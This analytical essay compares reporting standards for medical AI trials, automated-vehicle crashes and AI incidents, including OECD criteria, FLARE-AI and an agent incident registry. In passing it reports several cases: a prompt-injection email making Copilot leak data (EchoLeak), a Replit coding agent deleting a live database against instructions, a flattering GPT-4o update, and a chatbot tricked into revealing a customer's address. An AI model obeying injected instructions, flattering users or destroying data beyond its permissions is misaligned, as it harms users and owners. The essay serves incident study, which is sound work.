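In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) audited 65 trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared. The median trial complied with 90% of all the items and 86% of the items CONSORT-AI added. Much of this compliance probably had little to do with CONSORT-AI, since only ten trials mentioned using it and only three of the 52 journals required or recommended it. The scoring was also generous, because items that did not apply counted as successes and the auditors stopped requiring abstracts to name the type of AI model after seeing how many did not.

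The clearest failure was in reporting the algorithm's version, which only 20% of the trials stated. Developers can change an AI system considerably between versions, so a hospital that buys a system because of a trial may get a version that wasn't tested in it. Martindale and colleagues note that some AI medical devices now reach the market with supporting evidence that is years old.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) audited 74 reports of trials of generative AI, nearly all of which tested large language models. The reporting in these trials looks far worse on most items.

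| CONSORT-AI item | Martindale and colleagues, trials up to 2022 | Ko and colleagues, generative AI trials up to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 23% |
| Which input data were eligible | 74% | 4% |
| How the researchers obtained and selected inputs | 97% | 12% |
| Handling of poor-quality inputs | 63% | 0% |
| How the system fitted into the trial setting | 98% | 28% |
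| People's role in handling inputs | 97% | 34% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 36% |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 42% |

Stricter scoring probably accounts for much of the difference. Ko and colleagues broke each item into questions and counted the item as reported only if the paper answered every applicable question. For example, they asked eight questions about poor-quality inputs but only one about access to the system, and on the access item the two audits agree. A third audit, *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025), found 65% of applicable items adequately reported, a figure that Ko's team quotes.

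Ko's two reviewers agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.81), but they might not have agreed with Martindale's reviewers, because reviewers can interpret some CONSORT-AI items differently. Martindale's team had trouble telling the item on eligible input data from the one on poor-quality inputs, and could not easily say what would count as an error by a therapy chatbot.

Some CONSORT-AI items also fit generative AI badly. A rule about acceptable image quality suits software that analyses X-rays, but a medical chatbot's input is whatever the patient types. The guideline has no item for the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model), the settings that control how the model generates text, or the way users reach it. Two trials could report the same model version but test very different chatbots if one system prompt instructed the model to send worried patients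 to a doctor and the other to reassure them. TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for studies that develop or evaluate language models, recommends reporting details of prompts, but it was not written for randomised trials.

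## Mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required American companies that build or operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes on a standard form. Unlike doctors, who can ignore a disaster template without consequences, these companies have to use the form. The requirement, called the Standing General Order, covers public roads nationwide, and NHTSA has amended it three times, most recently in 2025.

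NHTSA issued the order to check whether manufacturers were meeting their legal duty to keep vehicles free of dangerous defects. The agency's earlier sources of prompt crash notices were limited and inconsistent between manufacturers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The order was therefore meant for finding defects rather than ranking companies, which explains much of what the form omits.

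### Who has to report, and when

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to the companies it names. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), an NHTSA notice renewing the data collection, puts their number at 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and operators of driverless fleets. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

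The rules depend on how much of the driving the system does. Level 2 systems steer and control speed, but a human driver has to supervise them constantly. Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) perform the whole driving task, at least in some conditions.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
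| A vehicle needs towing | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage only, above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage only, $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage only, $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

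Most terms have careful operational definitions. A "vulnerable road user" is anyone who isn't inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so a motorcyclist counts. A vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and makes another car swerve into a cyclist. The system counts as engaged if it was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without that window, a crash in which the system handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact would not appear in the data.

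The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from the vehicle, a customer, a news report or a lawsuit, and an allegation counts. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification, partly because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh.

### What changed in 2025

The original order was stricter. It required companies to report serious crashes within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023) lists towing among the triggers for reporting a Level 2 crash, and says any property damage or injury was enough to require a report for an automated driving system. The 2025 amendment dropped towing as a trigger for Level 2 reports and introduced the $1,000 threshold. It also stopped requiring scheduled updates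 with no new information and monthly reports from companies with no crashes.

NHTSA now estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319, although part of this reduction comes from better estimates. The agency argues that it seldom finds anything to act on in minor collisions. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, the advocacy group Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version exempts some crashes and does little about companies that under-report.

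The amendment also makes it harder to compare a company's crash reports over time. If another car rolled into a driverless taxi at a red light and did $600 of damage, the taxi's operator had to report it in May 2025 but not in July. A fleet could have the same crashes in two successive years and appear safer in the second. NHTSA is aware of the general problem, since it cited comparability with older data as one reason for keeping the 30-second window. Someone studying trends would have to remove the newly exempt crashes from the older files, which requires knowing the cost of the damage and who hit whom.

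Fourteen comments on the renewal proposed changes, though most of the fourteen supported it. In May 2026 NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. The current order lasts three years from April 2025.

### What the form records and what the public sees

Each report identifies the company and the vehicle, and describes the road, what the vehicle hit, how each vehicle was moving before the crash, whether air bags deployed and the most severe injury alleged. It also includes a written narrative. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* defines each column in the public files and logs changes to them. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) began with 137 columns from the older form and merged overlapping ones until 36 remained.

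Companies must fill in every field but may have to answer that they don't know, so counting blanks reveals little about a report's quality. For example, a car might transmit a signal that its air bag has deployed when its manufacturer doesn't know whether anyone was hurt. A company must update a five-day report if it later learns something important, but it doesn't have to seek out more information. NHTSA expects updates for about 9% of the five-day reports on Level 2 systems and 4% of those on automated driving systems. These percentages don't measure how many reports remain incomplete, because a company that learns nothing more doesn't file an update.

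Researchers often discard incomplete records, which is normal practice in statistics. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) analysed reports on automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025, and kept 1,477 crashes after removing those that had invalid injury labels or lacked values its model needed. If some companies complete the form more carefully than others, the careful ones will be over-represented in the remaining data.

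Companies have sometimes misreported even the most basic field, the type of system in use. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that carries the data, explains that some Level 2 systems were labelled as automated driving systems and vice versa. A company can also answer "Unknown, see Narrative", and NHTSA leaves those reports out of its charts.

Companies can claim confidentiality for three fields in a crash report: the version of the automation, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions the automation was designed for). If they follow the procedure, NHTSA withholds the information until its chief counsel rules on the claim. In the narrative, companies must bracket the specific words they want withheld, and NHTSA tells them to keep such claims narrow. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension*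 (2026) objected that narratives can help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred.

The software version matters just as much. If a company's cars hit parked vehicles ten times in spring and not at all in summer, an outsider who can't see the version can't tell whether an update fixed the fault. Reports of medical AI trials usually omit the version altogether, whereas NHTSA receives it but the public may not. When NHTSA investigates a suspected defect, outsiders may therefore be unable to check its conclusions.

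### More reports than crashes, and crashes without reports

One crash can produce several rows in the data. An updated report keeps the original's number but appears as a new version. Two companies, such as the vehicle's maker and the developer of its software, may also report the same crash. Since 2025, only one of them generally has to file unless they have materially different information, but each remains responsible for ensuring that a report is filed.

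NHTSA adds a "Same Incident ID" so that users can group reports of one crash, but warns that the ID can be wrong or missing if a company mistypes the vehicle identification number. Researchers have also matched reports themselves. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity* removed one record from any pair with the same place and time, while *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* compared timing, the vehicles' movements, the other party and the injuries. Matching is harder with the public files, which give only the month of a crash and hide the last six digits of the vehicle identification number, so similar reports from two companies in the same city and month could describe one crash or two.

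*Exploratory analysis of injury severity* says NHTSA checked every record by hand for invalid, missing or duplicate data. NHTSA says the files are the companies' own submissions, apart from redactions and five fields that it generates. Anyone who relied on the paper's description might not match up reports of the same crash, and so might count some crashes twice.

Unreported crashes are a bigger problem than duplicate reports, at least for Level 2 systems. Most cars with these systems belong to private owners, and manufacturers vary widely in how much data their cars send back. Some manufacturers learn of a crash almost immediately, while others hear of it only if the owner complains, and even then the owner may not mention that the system was on.

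Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year involving their Level 2 cars. The first receives data from its cars and learns of 90, while the second relies on customers to report crashes and learns of 15. Both report every crash they know about, as the order requires, but the second looks six times safer. In the terms used for medical registries, their case completeness is 90% and 15%. NHTSA gives this as a reason not to treat the data as representative of all crashes. A manufacturer that installs better equipment for collecting crash data will also see its count rise because it learns of more crashes.

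Automated driving systems usually have many sensors and good data links, so their operators should miss far fewer crashes. Comparing the two kinds of system would therefore be misleading even if both had to report the same crashes.

NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies should have reported, much as the Norwegian cardiac arrest audit searched independent records for missing cases. For Level 2 cars, though, police records are a poor second source, because an officer at the roadside can't easily tell what a car's software was doing half a minute before the crash. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) examined Texas, where the crash form has a field for automation. Between March 2023 and July 2024, police recorded some automation in only 4,645 vehicles, or 0.23% of those in crashes, far below what insurance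 data suggest. The level of automation was unknown for 48% of the 4,645.

### The missing miles

Even a complete list of crashes would not show which company's vehicles are safest. The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. A fleet with 60 crashes in 30 million miles has six times as many crashes as a fleet with ten in one million miles, but a fifth as many per mile. NHTSA warns users of the data about this problem. The older data include a "mileage" field, but it describes only the vehicle that crashed, so adding up its values would leave out the miles driven by vehicles that never crashed.

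In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to collect total mileage. The agency refused, saying that the order is an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that the agency can request mileage in an investigation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes monitoring incidents, for which the order works well, from comparing systems, which requires a separate design.

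The distinction is sound, but the burden of reporting mileage looks small for automated driving systems. NHTSA expects about 67 companies to report crashes involving these systems. If each company also filed a mileage figure every month and spent two hours on it, the time NHTSA allows for a whole crash report, that would add 1,608 hours a year, or about 8%, to the time the order takes now. The objection is stronger for Level 2 systems, because a manufacturer whose cars send back little data may not know how far people drive with the system on. Researchers can't easily estimate that distance either. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* found no state that records automation features when it registers a vehicle.

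Researchers who want to calculate crash rates have to get the miles driven from another source. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did this for Waymo and Cruise, two driverless taxi companies, in San Francisco from March 2022 to July 2023. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for such services, publishes the driverless miles under each permit every quarter. It also publishes crashes under its "deployment" permits, but companies don't report crashes to it under its "pilot" permits, so the study took those from the federal data.

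For Waymo this was simple, because all of its driverless crashes in the period should have fallen under its pilot permit. Cruise held both pilot and deployment permits, and the federal form doesn't record which one a trip came under. The study therefore subtracted the crashes in the commission's deployment reports from the federal total and attributed the rest to the pilot.

A hypothetical example shows how much this depends on the two sources matching. Suppose a company has 50 driverless crashes in the federal data and 35 in the commission's deployment reports, which leaves 15 for the pilot. If the pilot vehicles drove 300,000 miles, their rate is 50 crashes per million miles. But if five of the federal records are duplicates, the true total is 45, the pilot had ten crashes, and its rate is 33 per million. The duplicates inflate the total by 11% and the pilot's rate by about 50%, because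 the whole error falls on the pilot's smaller count.

The subtraction is also valid only if both agencies define a crash the same way and the crashes happened in the same period and area as the miles. If the commission counted a light scrape that the federal order doesn't cover, the pilot would look safer than it was.

Comparing the result with human drivers also requires matching driving conditions and crash reporting. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) says national crash rates are often not comparable because of differences in driving environment, vehicle age and the definition of a severe crash. Driverless taxis work in busy city streets, while a national average includes long stretches of empty motorway. Their operators also report small collisions that human drivers would settle between themselves. If human drivers on the same streets had 50 crashes per million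 miles but reported only 20 to the police, a driverless fleet with 40 would look twice as dangerous as the human drivers even though it was safer.

### California's disengagement reports

Unlike NHTSA, California collected mileage but never tightly defined the events it counted. From 2014 it required companies testing automated vehicles to report each year how often their vehicles "disengaged". *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, a press release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), reported more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025.

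*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode after a failure of the technology, or when safe operation required it. The California DMV's press release uses a broader description, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technology failure "or other concern". The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rule's abolition, is broader still and describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, even a routine one. Because the regulator described its own rule in three different ways, companies were unlikely to interpret it the same way.

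Two hypothetical companies each drive a million test miles, and each company's safety drivers take control 100 times. The first company reports all 100 as disengagements. Engineers at the second replay each case in a simulator, decide that the car would have coped in 95 of them, and report five. The first company's reported figure is 10,000 miles per disengagement, and the second's is 200,000. Journalists and analysts used this ratio to rank companies every year, although it partly measured how each company interpreted the rule. It also made cautious companies look worse, since a company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would have more disengagements to report.

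California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The rules abolish disengagement reports. Companies had argued that many disengagements are routine and have little to do with safety, and the DMV agreed. The rules gave companies 120 days to prepare for four monthly reports on their test vehicles.

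| Monthly report | What companies count |
|---|---|
| System failures, with a safety driver | Each time the driver takes over in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations, without a driver | Each stoppage, with its length, how the vehicle was moved, and whether it blocked emergency services or stood on rail tracks |
| Hard braking | Each loss of at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more |
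| Miles | Distance in autonomous mode for each vehicle, separately for testing with and without a driver |

The braking rule is the best operational definition of the four, because a computer can apply it to a vehicle's log without anyone judging whether the braking was justified. The DMV dropped a proposal that companies explain the causes of each braking event, because people would have had to review the events one by one. It also excluded slower roads so that harmless braking would not mislead the public about safety.

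California DMV now requires the full federal crash report on the federal timetable, and would keep requiring it if NHTSA withdrew the order. Since the state also receives mileage data, it can calculate crash rates for test fleets without the subtraction that the San Francisco study needed. Companies must also confirm when they have nothing to report for a month, so the DMV can tell whether they had no crashes to report or forgot to file, a check that NHTSA gave up in 2025.

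The rule on system failures still leaves room for interpretation. Companies have to report a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have ended harmlessly. But if a safety driver grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a kerb, the company has to decide whether the driver was responding to a malfunction or just being careful. The company has a reason to prefer the second answer, since the DMV can now limit a fleet's size, locations or speed on safety grounds, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports.

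## What AI incident forms ask for and what they leave out

The companies that report crashes to NHTSA have engineers, vehicle data and a legal duty to file. AI incident reporting is voluntary except in the few places where the law prescribes a form. Where it is voluntary, the person filling in the form may be a customer who got dangerous advice from a chatbot, or a volunteer who read about the incident in the news. The compulsory fields therefore tend to cover what such a person would know, chiefly what happened and what harm it did, and seldom include what an engineer would need to find the cause.

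### The OECD's 29 criteria

To build the OECD's framework, Perset and colleagues took 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor (which finds incidents in news reports), and the AI Incident Database. They included ten criteria because these appeared in at least three of the sources, and 19 others because they seemed essential to describing an incident, such as the identity of the person submitting the report. An expert group discussed the work at four meetings in 2024, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body, approved the result that December.

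Counting how many sources use a criterion favours information that is easy to find, because two of the four sources are collections of published incidents and a third is a collection of published recalls. The cardiac arrest groups could draw on a decade of use for their 2004 revision, whereas the OECD left testing until after approval, when it planned to open its monitor to public submissions.

Seven of the 29 criteria are compulsory:

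- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm

The date, the country, the developer, and the system's name and version are all optional, so a report can meet every requirement without identifying the AI system. Most descriptions would presumably name it, but someone would have to extract the names from the text to count incidents by model.

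This leniency is reasonable because the OECD wanted anyone to be able to report, and a job applicant rejected by a screening program may have no way to learn which program it was. Perset and colleagues also allow other schemes to make more of the criteria compulsory.

### Copies of the OECD list

In March 2026, ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the OECD's list of 29 fields into a data format. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) adds one field for the version of the format, making 30. The eight compulsory fields are the version field and the seven that the OECD makes compulsory.

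Copying introduced some mistakes. The severity options include "incident" twice and omit "disaster". The list of tasks an AI system might perform omits "content generation", the OECD option that best fits a program that writes text or makes pictures. The main text defines one compulsory field as the location of supporting material, while the code in the annex defines it as the organisation that developed or deployed the AI. Two programmers who relied on different pages would put a web link and a company name in the same field. The code also lacks several commas, so software would reject it as printed. These errors are easy to fix, but they suggest that nobody had tried the published version on real reports.

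ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets out a format for directory entries that help people find databases and specifications. The format has five compulsory fields and doesn't describe incidents themselves. Its drafters had concluded that AI safety and AI security need different information, and that outside collectors, governments and companies are three separate groups of users. Instead of having to agree on one record, each group can publish its own format and list it in the directory. This should make databases easier to find, but two databases in the same directory may still define an incident differently.

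The OECD also asked the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to adopt its list. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of 2026 slides by the project's editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 fields that is meant to stay compatible with the OECD's list and is expected to become a standard in October 2027. The original proposal covered incidents "that have occurred", according to BSI's notice of it, *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, but the draft's definition covers any event that results or can result in harm, including near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards. A database that adopted the new standard could therefore report a sharp rise in incidents without changing any OECD field.

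Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote its list of key components for compulsory reporting, but suggests that voluntary schemes use it too. The components include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET drew on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity, and on existing trackers of AI harms. It deliberately kept the components general, so a regulator would still have to write the operational definitions. Its most useful recommendation may be an independent agency to investigate facts that nobody can discern when the first report is filed, and that a form therefore can't collect.

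### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, gets most of its detail from people other than the submitter, who has to fill in seven of 19 fields. Editors then review the report, and annotators classify it using separate taxonomies (lists of categories). One, from CSET, has 70 criteria for describing harm, and another has 18 for the system's goals, methods and causes of failure. The annotators work mainly from news articles, which limits what they can establish.

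*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The database classifies the cause as "distributional bias", a broad label for skewed data. With the developer's records, an investigator might have been able to tell whether, for example, the instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers were at fault. Broad labels can also hide differences between incidents. The paper cites two accidents involving the same automated vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. Both could appear in a database as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause.

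### Twelve forms compared

Longpre and colleagues audited 12 reporting forms from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They read the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since. The OECD's form was not yet open to the public, but some governments, including the Dutch government, used it internally.

| Form | Compulsory fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Categories offered |
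|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security faults | 4 | 7 | No | Flaws |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Flaws, tactics |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | No | Domains |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | Harms |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | None |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | No | Harms |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Flaws |
| AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents | 9 | 10 | No | None |
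| Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty programme | 9 | 10 | No | Tactics |
| CERT Coordination Center, for software vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | None |
| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No | Impacts, harms |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Impacts |

The ranges arise because some forms add questions depending on earlier answers. A longer form doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 of the kinds that Longpre's team looked for, while the OECD's 29 fields cover 21.

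The categories are a bigger obstacle to combining reports. Suppose a researcher tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's address. On Google's form, she would choose a type of flaw, on Mozilla's an attacker's tactic, and on the OECD's a type of harm. All three answers could be right, but no standard table converts one into another. If the flaw affects several companies' models, she has to find and fill out a form for each company, because developers rarely pass reports on to competitors.

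Only three of the forms allow anonymous reports, so an employee who fears retaliation might not come forward. Only two, CERT's and Google's, ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, although recipients said they need this to decide what to fix first. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on reporting AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which can be a crime to possess even as evidence. Most forms also lack separate fields for details about the model other than its name.

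The audit compared only the questions on the forms, so it doesn't show how often reporters fill in the optional fields, where most of the technical detail would go.

### A single form for every recipient

Longpre's team designed FLARE-AI to replace this repeated work with one form. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form stops and refers the reporter to the proper authorities. The first two answers determine which questions follow, so someone reporting an accidental error doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods.

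FLARE-AI has six compulsory fields (an appendix gives the number as six to eight), and a reporter who wants to add detail can fill in up to 30. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable file, which the reporter can keep or send to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. It can also convert the file to the formats that some of these recipients use. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its servers.

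Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from incident databases, safety groups, security coordinators, bug bounty platforms and policy organisations. Most of the organisations were North American or European. The experts commented on early versions of the form, and security researchers used the prototypes to report real flaws they had found. The team revised the form in response to comments, whereas the cardiac arrest group held votes that required a set level of agreement.

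People who report flaws wanted a short form, and the companies that receive the reports wanted a thorough one. The compromise was to make the extra detail optional, much as the cardiac arrest group made most of its new items supplementary. The form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, because a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to each of them but a lot across millions. Contact details became optional, and reporters can now answer "unknown" for the AI system, since some had been forced to guess.

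Even so, the form may not fix the problem with model names. The sample report that Longpre and colleagues publish lists the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)" and the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo". The system entry combines three ways of reaching the model, and OpenAI used the version name for several successive versions. The sample is only an illustration, but a real reporter could fill in the form the same way.

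Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, speeds up the response to them or improves coordination between companies. Longpre and colleagues leave all three questions to future research. The sessions with security researchers showed where the wording confused people but gave little evidence of whether a busy user will file a report. A simpler version of the disaster template brought in very few reports, and flaw reporters may likewise lack time or a reason to report. FLARE-AI does have the advantage over that template that a report can lead to a repair and one submission replaces several.

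### What investigators would need

Ezell and colleagues started with the possible causes of incidents involving AI agents and worked out which records would reveal them. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a bank account. The cause of an incident may lie in how the developer built the system, the situation in which someone used it, or how the agent handled its instructions, and each leaves different evidence.

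Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) show in *The Agent Incident Registry* how little of that evidence becomes public. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports, and found 602 candidate events, or 487 after merging duplicates. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. If the source doesn't establish a fact, the registry marks the field as unknown rather than "no", which makes it possible to count the gaps. The cardiac arrest template similarly has separate answers for "no" and "not recorded".

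The table sets seven kinds of missing information beside the closest match among the OECD's criteria.

| Information | Closest OECD criterion |
|---|---|
| Exact version and access route | Name and version, optional free text |
| System settings | None |
| Activity logs | Supporting material, compulsory but undefined |
| Tools and permissions | Maximum level of autonomy, optional |
| Safeguards active at the time | None |
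| How anyone detected the event | None |
| Number of uses | Breadth of deployment, optional |

**Version and access route.** In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. A record that lists only "GPT-4o" doesn't show whether the incident happened before or after the update. The access route also matters because a developer's own website usually adds a system prompt, while a programmer who connects to the same model directly may get none.

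**Settings.** In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, blamed a change to the system prompt. If an incident form has no field for the system prompt, an analyst might blame the model's training and recommend the wrong fix. To reproduce an incident, investigators also need the settings that control how random the model's answers are.

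An activity log contains all of a system's inputs and outputs, including web pages it read, commands it issued and any reasoning it wrote down. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. The public notices about the flaw, called EchoLeak, describe what happened but not why Copilot complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The log could help settle this, although Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process behind its actions.

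**Tools and permissions.** Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made changes that left the machine unusable. Preventing a repeat requires knowing whether the task needed such broad access. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for tool access, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records.

**Safeguards.** A system that takes a harmful action may have had no safeguard, one that someone had switched off, or one that was on and failed. For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources have no information on how any safeguard performed. Successful safeguards rarely make the news, so even complete records of failures would not show how often safeguards succeed. Missing information about safeguards can also make incidents harder to classify. In slides about the AI Incident Database, McGregor distinguishes accidents, attacks on AI systems and deliberate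 misuse, but notes that misuse becomes a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request. An analyst who doesn't know what the model was supposed to refuse can't tell whether the misuse was also a security incident.

**Detection.** The registry records how each event was discovered. This distinguishes a customer who lost data from a researcher who showed in a test that data could be lost, since the two may file similar reports about the same product.

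| How the event came to light | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Actual harm occurred in 89% of cases in the first two groups and fewer than 2% of cases in the others. If a database combines all four groups without a field for detection, AI will seem to become safer whenever researchers publish more demonstrations.

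One person assigned or settled the original labels behind these counts, and a second person checked them with those labels visible, so the registry has no measure of inter-rater agreement. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.

### Why news reports cannot give a rate

The seventh missing item is the number of times the system was used, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. The incident count in public records is also unreliable, because they include only the incidents that somebody chose to publish.

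In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI system (one that produces text, code or other content) took the action itself, and 81 of these, or 24%, involved actual harm. That share depends on which publishers are included. It rises to 31% without the largest source, an independent research site, and to 40% without the ten largest, so it doesn't measure how often agent failures cause harm.

A comparison between types of agent is just as fragile. Among those 336 records, actual harm occurred in 8% of cases involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. This gap may reflect the kinds of records rather than autonomy, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, the rates of harm are nearly the same, at six of seven cases for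 assistants and 30 of 33 for autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion about autonomy, and seven assistant cases would be far too few to support one.

Databases that rely on journalists have the same weakness. The OECD's monitor takes its incidents from reputable news outlets, which it selects partly by web traffic. These outlets are more likely to report a mistake by a well-known chatbot than the same mistake by an obscure one.

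Suppose that in one year the news covers 40 incidents involving chatbot A and ten involving chatbot B. If people had 2 billion conversations with A and 100 million with B, the reported rate is one incident per 50 million conversations for A and one per 10 million for B, so B's rate is five times higher even though A has four times as many reported incidents. If journalists also hear of one in ten of A's incidents but only one in a hundred of B's, the true rates are one per 5 million and one per 100,000, and B's is 50 times higher. Usage figures correct for the difference in use but not for the difference in reporting, which requires an estimate of case completeness, the share of incidents that get reported.

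### Which uses to count

The OECD's "breadth of deployment" field has four main options, ranging from a pilot project to deployment across several sectors or countries. A product with 10,000 users and one with 100 million could both be in the top category. Someone reporting an incident can't be expected to know more than that, so usage figures would have to come from the companies that run the systems, probably in a separate monthly report for each model version.

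The most informative count is the number of times an incident could have happened. No single unit works for all AI incidents the way miles driven works for crashes.

| Incident | Possible denominator |
|---|---|
| A chatbot gives harmful advice | Conversations, ideally on that subject |
| An agent deletes data | Tasks in which it had permission to delete |
| Hidden instructions hijack an agent | Tasks in which it read outside content |
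| Software wrongly rejects applicants | Applications it processed |

In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million coding tasks a year, 50,000 of them with permission to alter a live database, and delete five databases by mistake. The rate is one deletion per 2 million tasks overall, which sounds negligible, but one per 10,000 among tasks in which a deletion was possible. A customer about to grant that permission would want to know the second figure. Publishing both would follow the example of the cardiac arrest template, which has two survival rates.

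Developers could produce many of these counts from records they already have. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store logs with the time, the model version and an anonymised session number, and a program could tally such logs without anyone reading the conversations. The program would have to run promptly, because companies delete logs. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies.

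Some uses would remain hard to count. When another company builds a product on a developer's model, the developer sees the requests but may not know what they are for, so that company would have to report as well. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, nobody has a full count. Tasks also vary in length, and an agent that works for two days has more chances to do damage than one that works for two minutes. Counting actions, such as commands issued or payments made, would help with long tasks.

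### Burden, privacy and trade secrets

An ordinary user couldn't complete a form with all seven items, because they don't know the model's settings, and they might give up on seeing the question. The user and the developer could instead fill in different fields. People who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the log. On a public form, the user could similarly describe what happened and supply the ID, and the developer could add the version, settings, tools and safeguards. That would reduce the burden on reporters, but it depends on the developer's cooperation.

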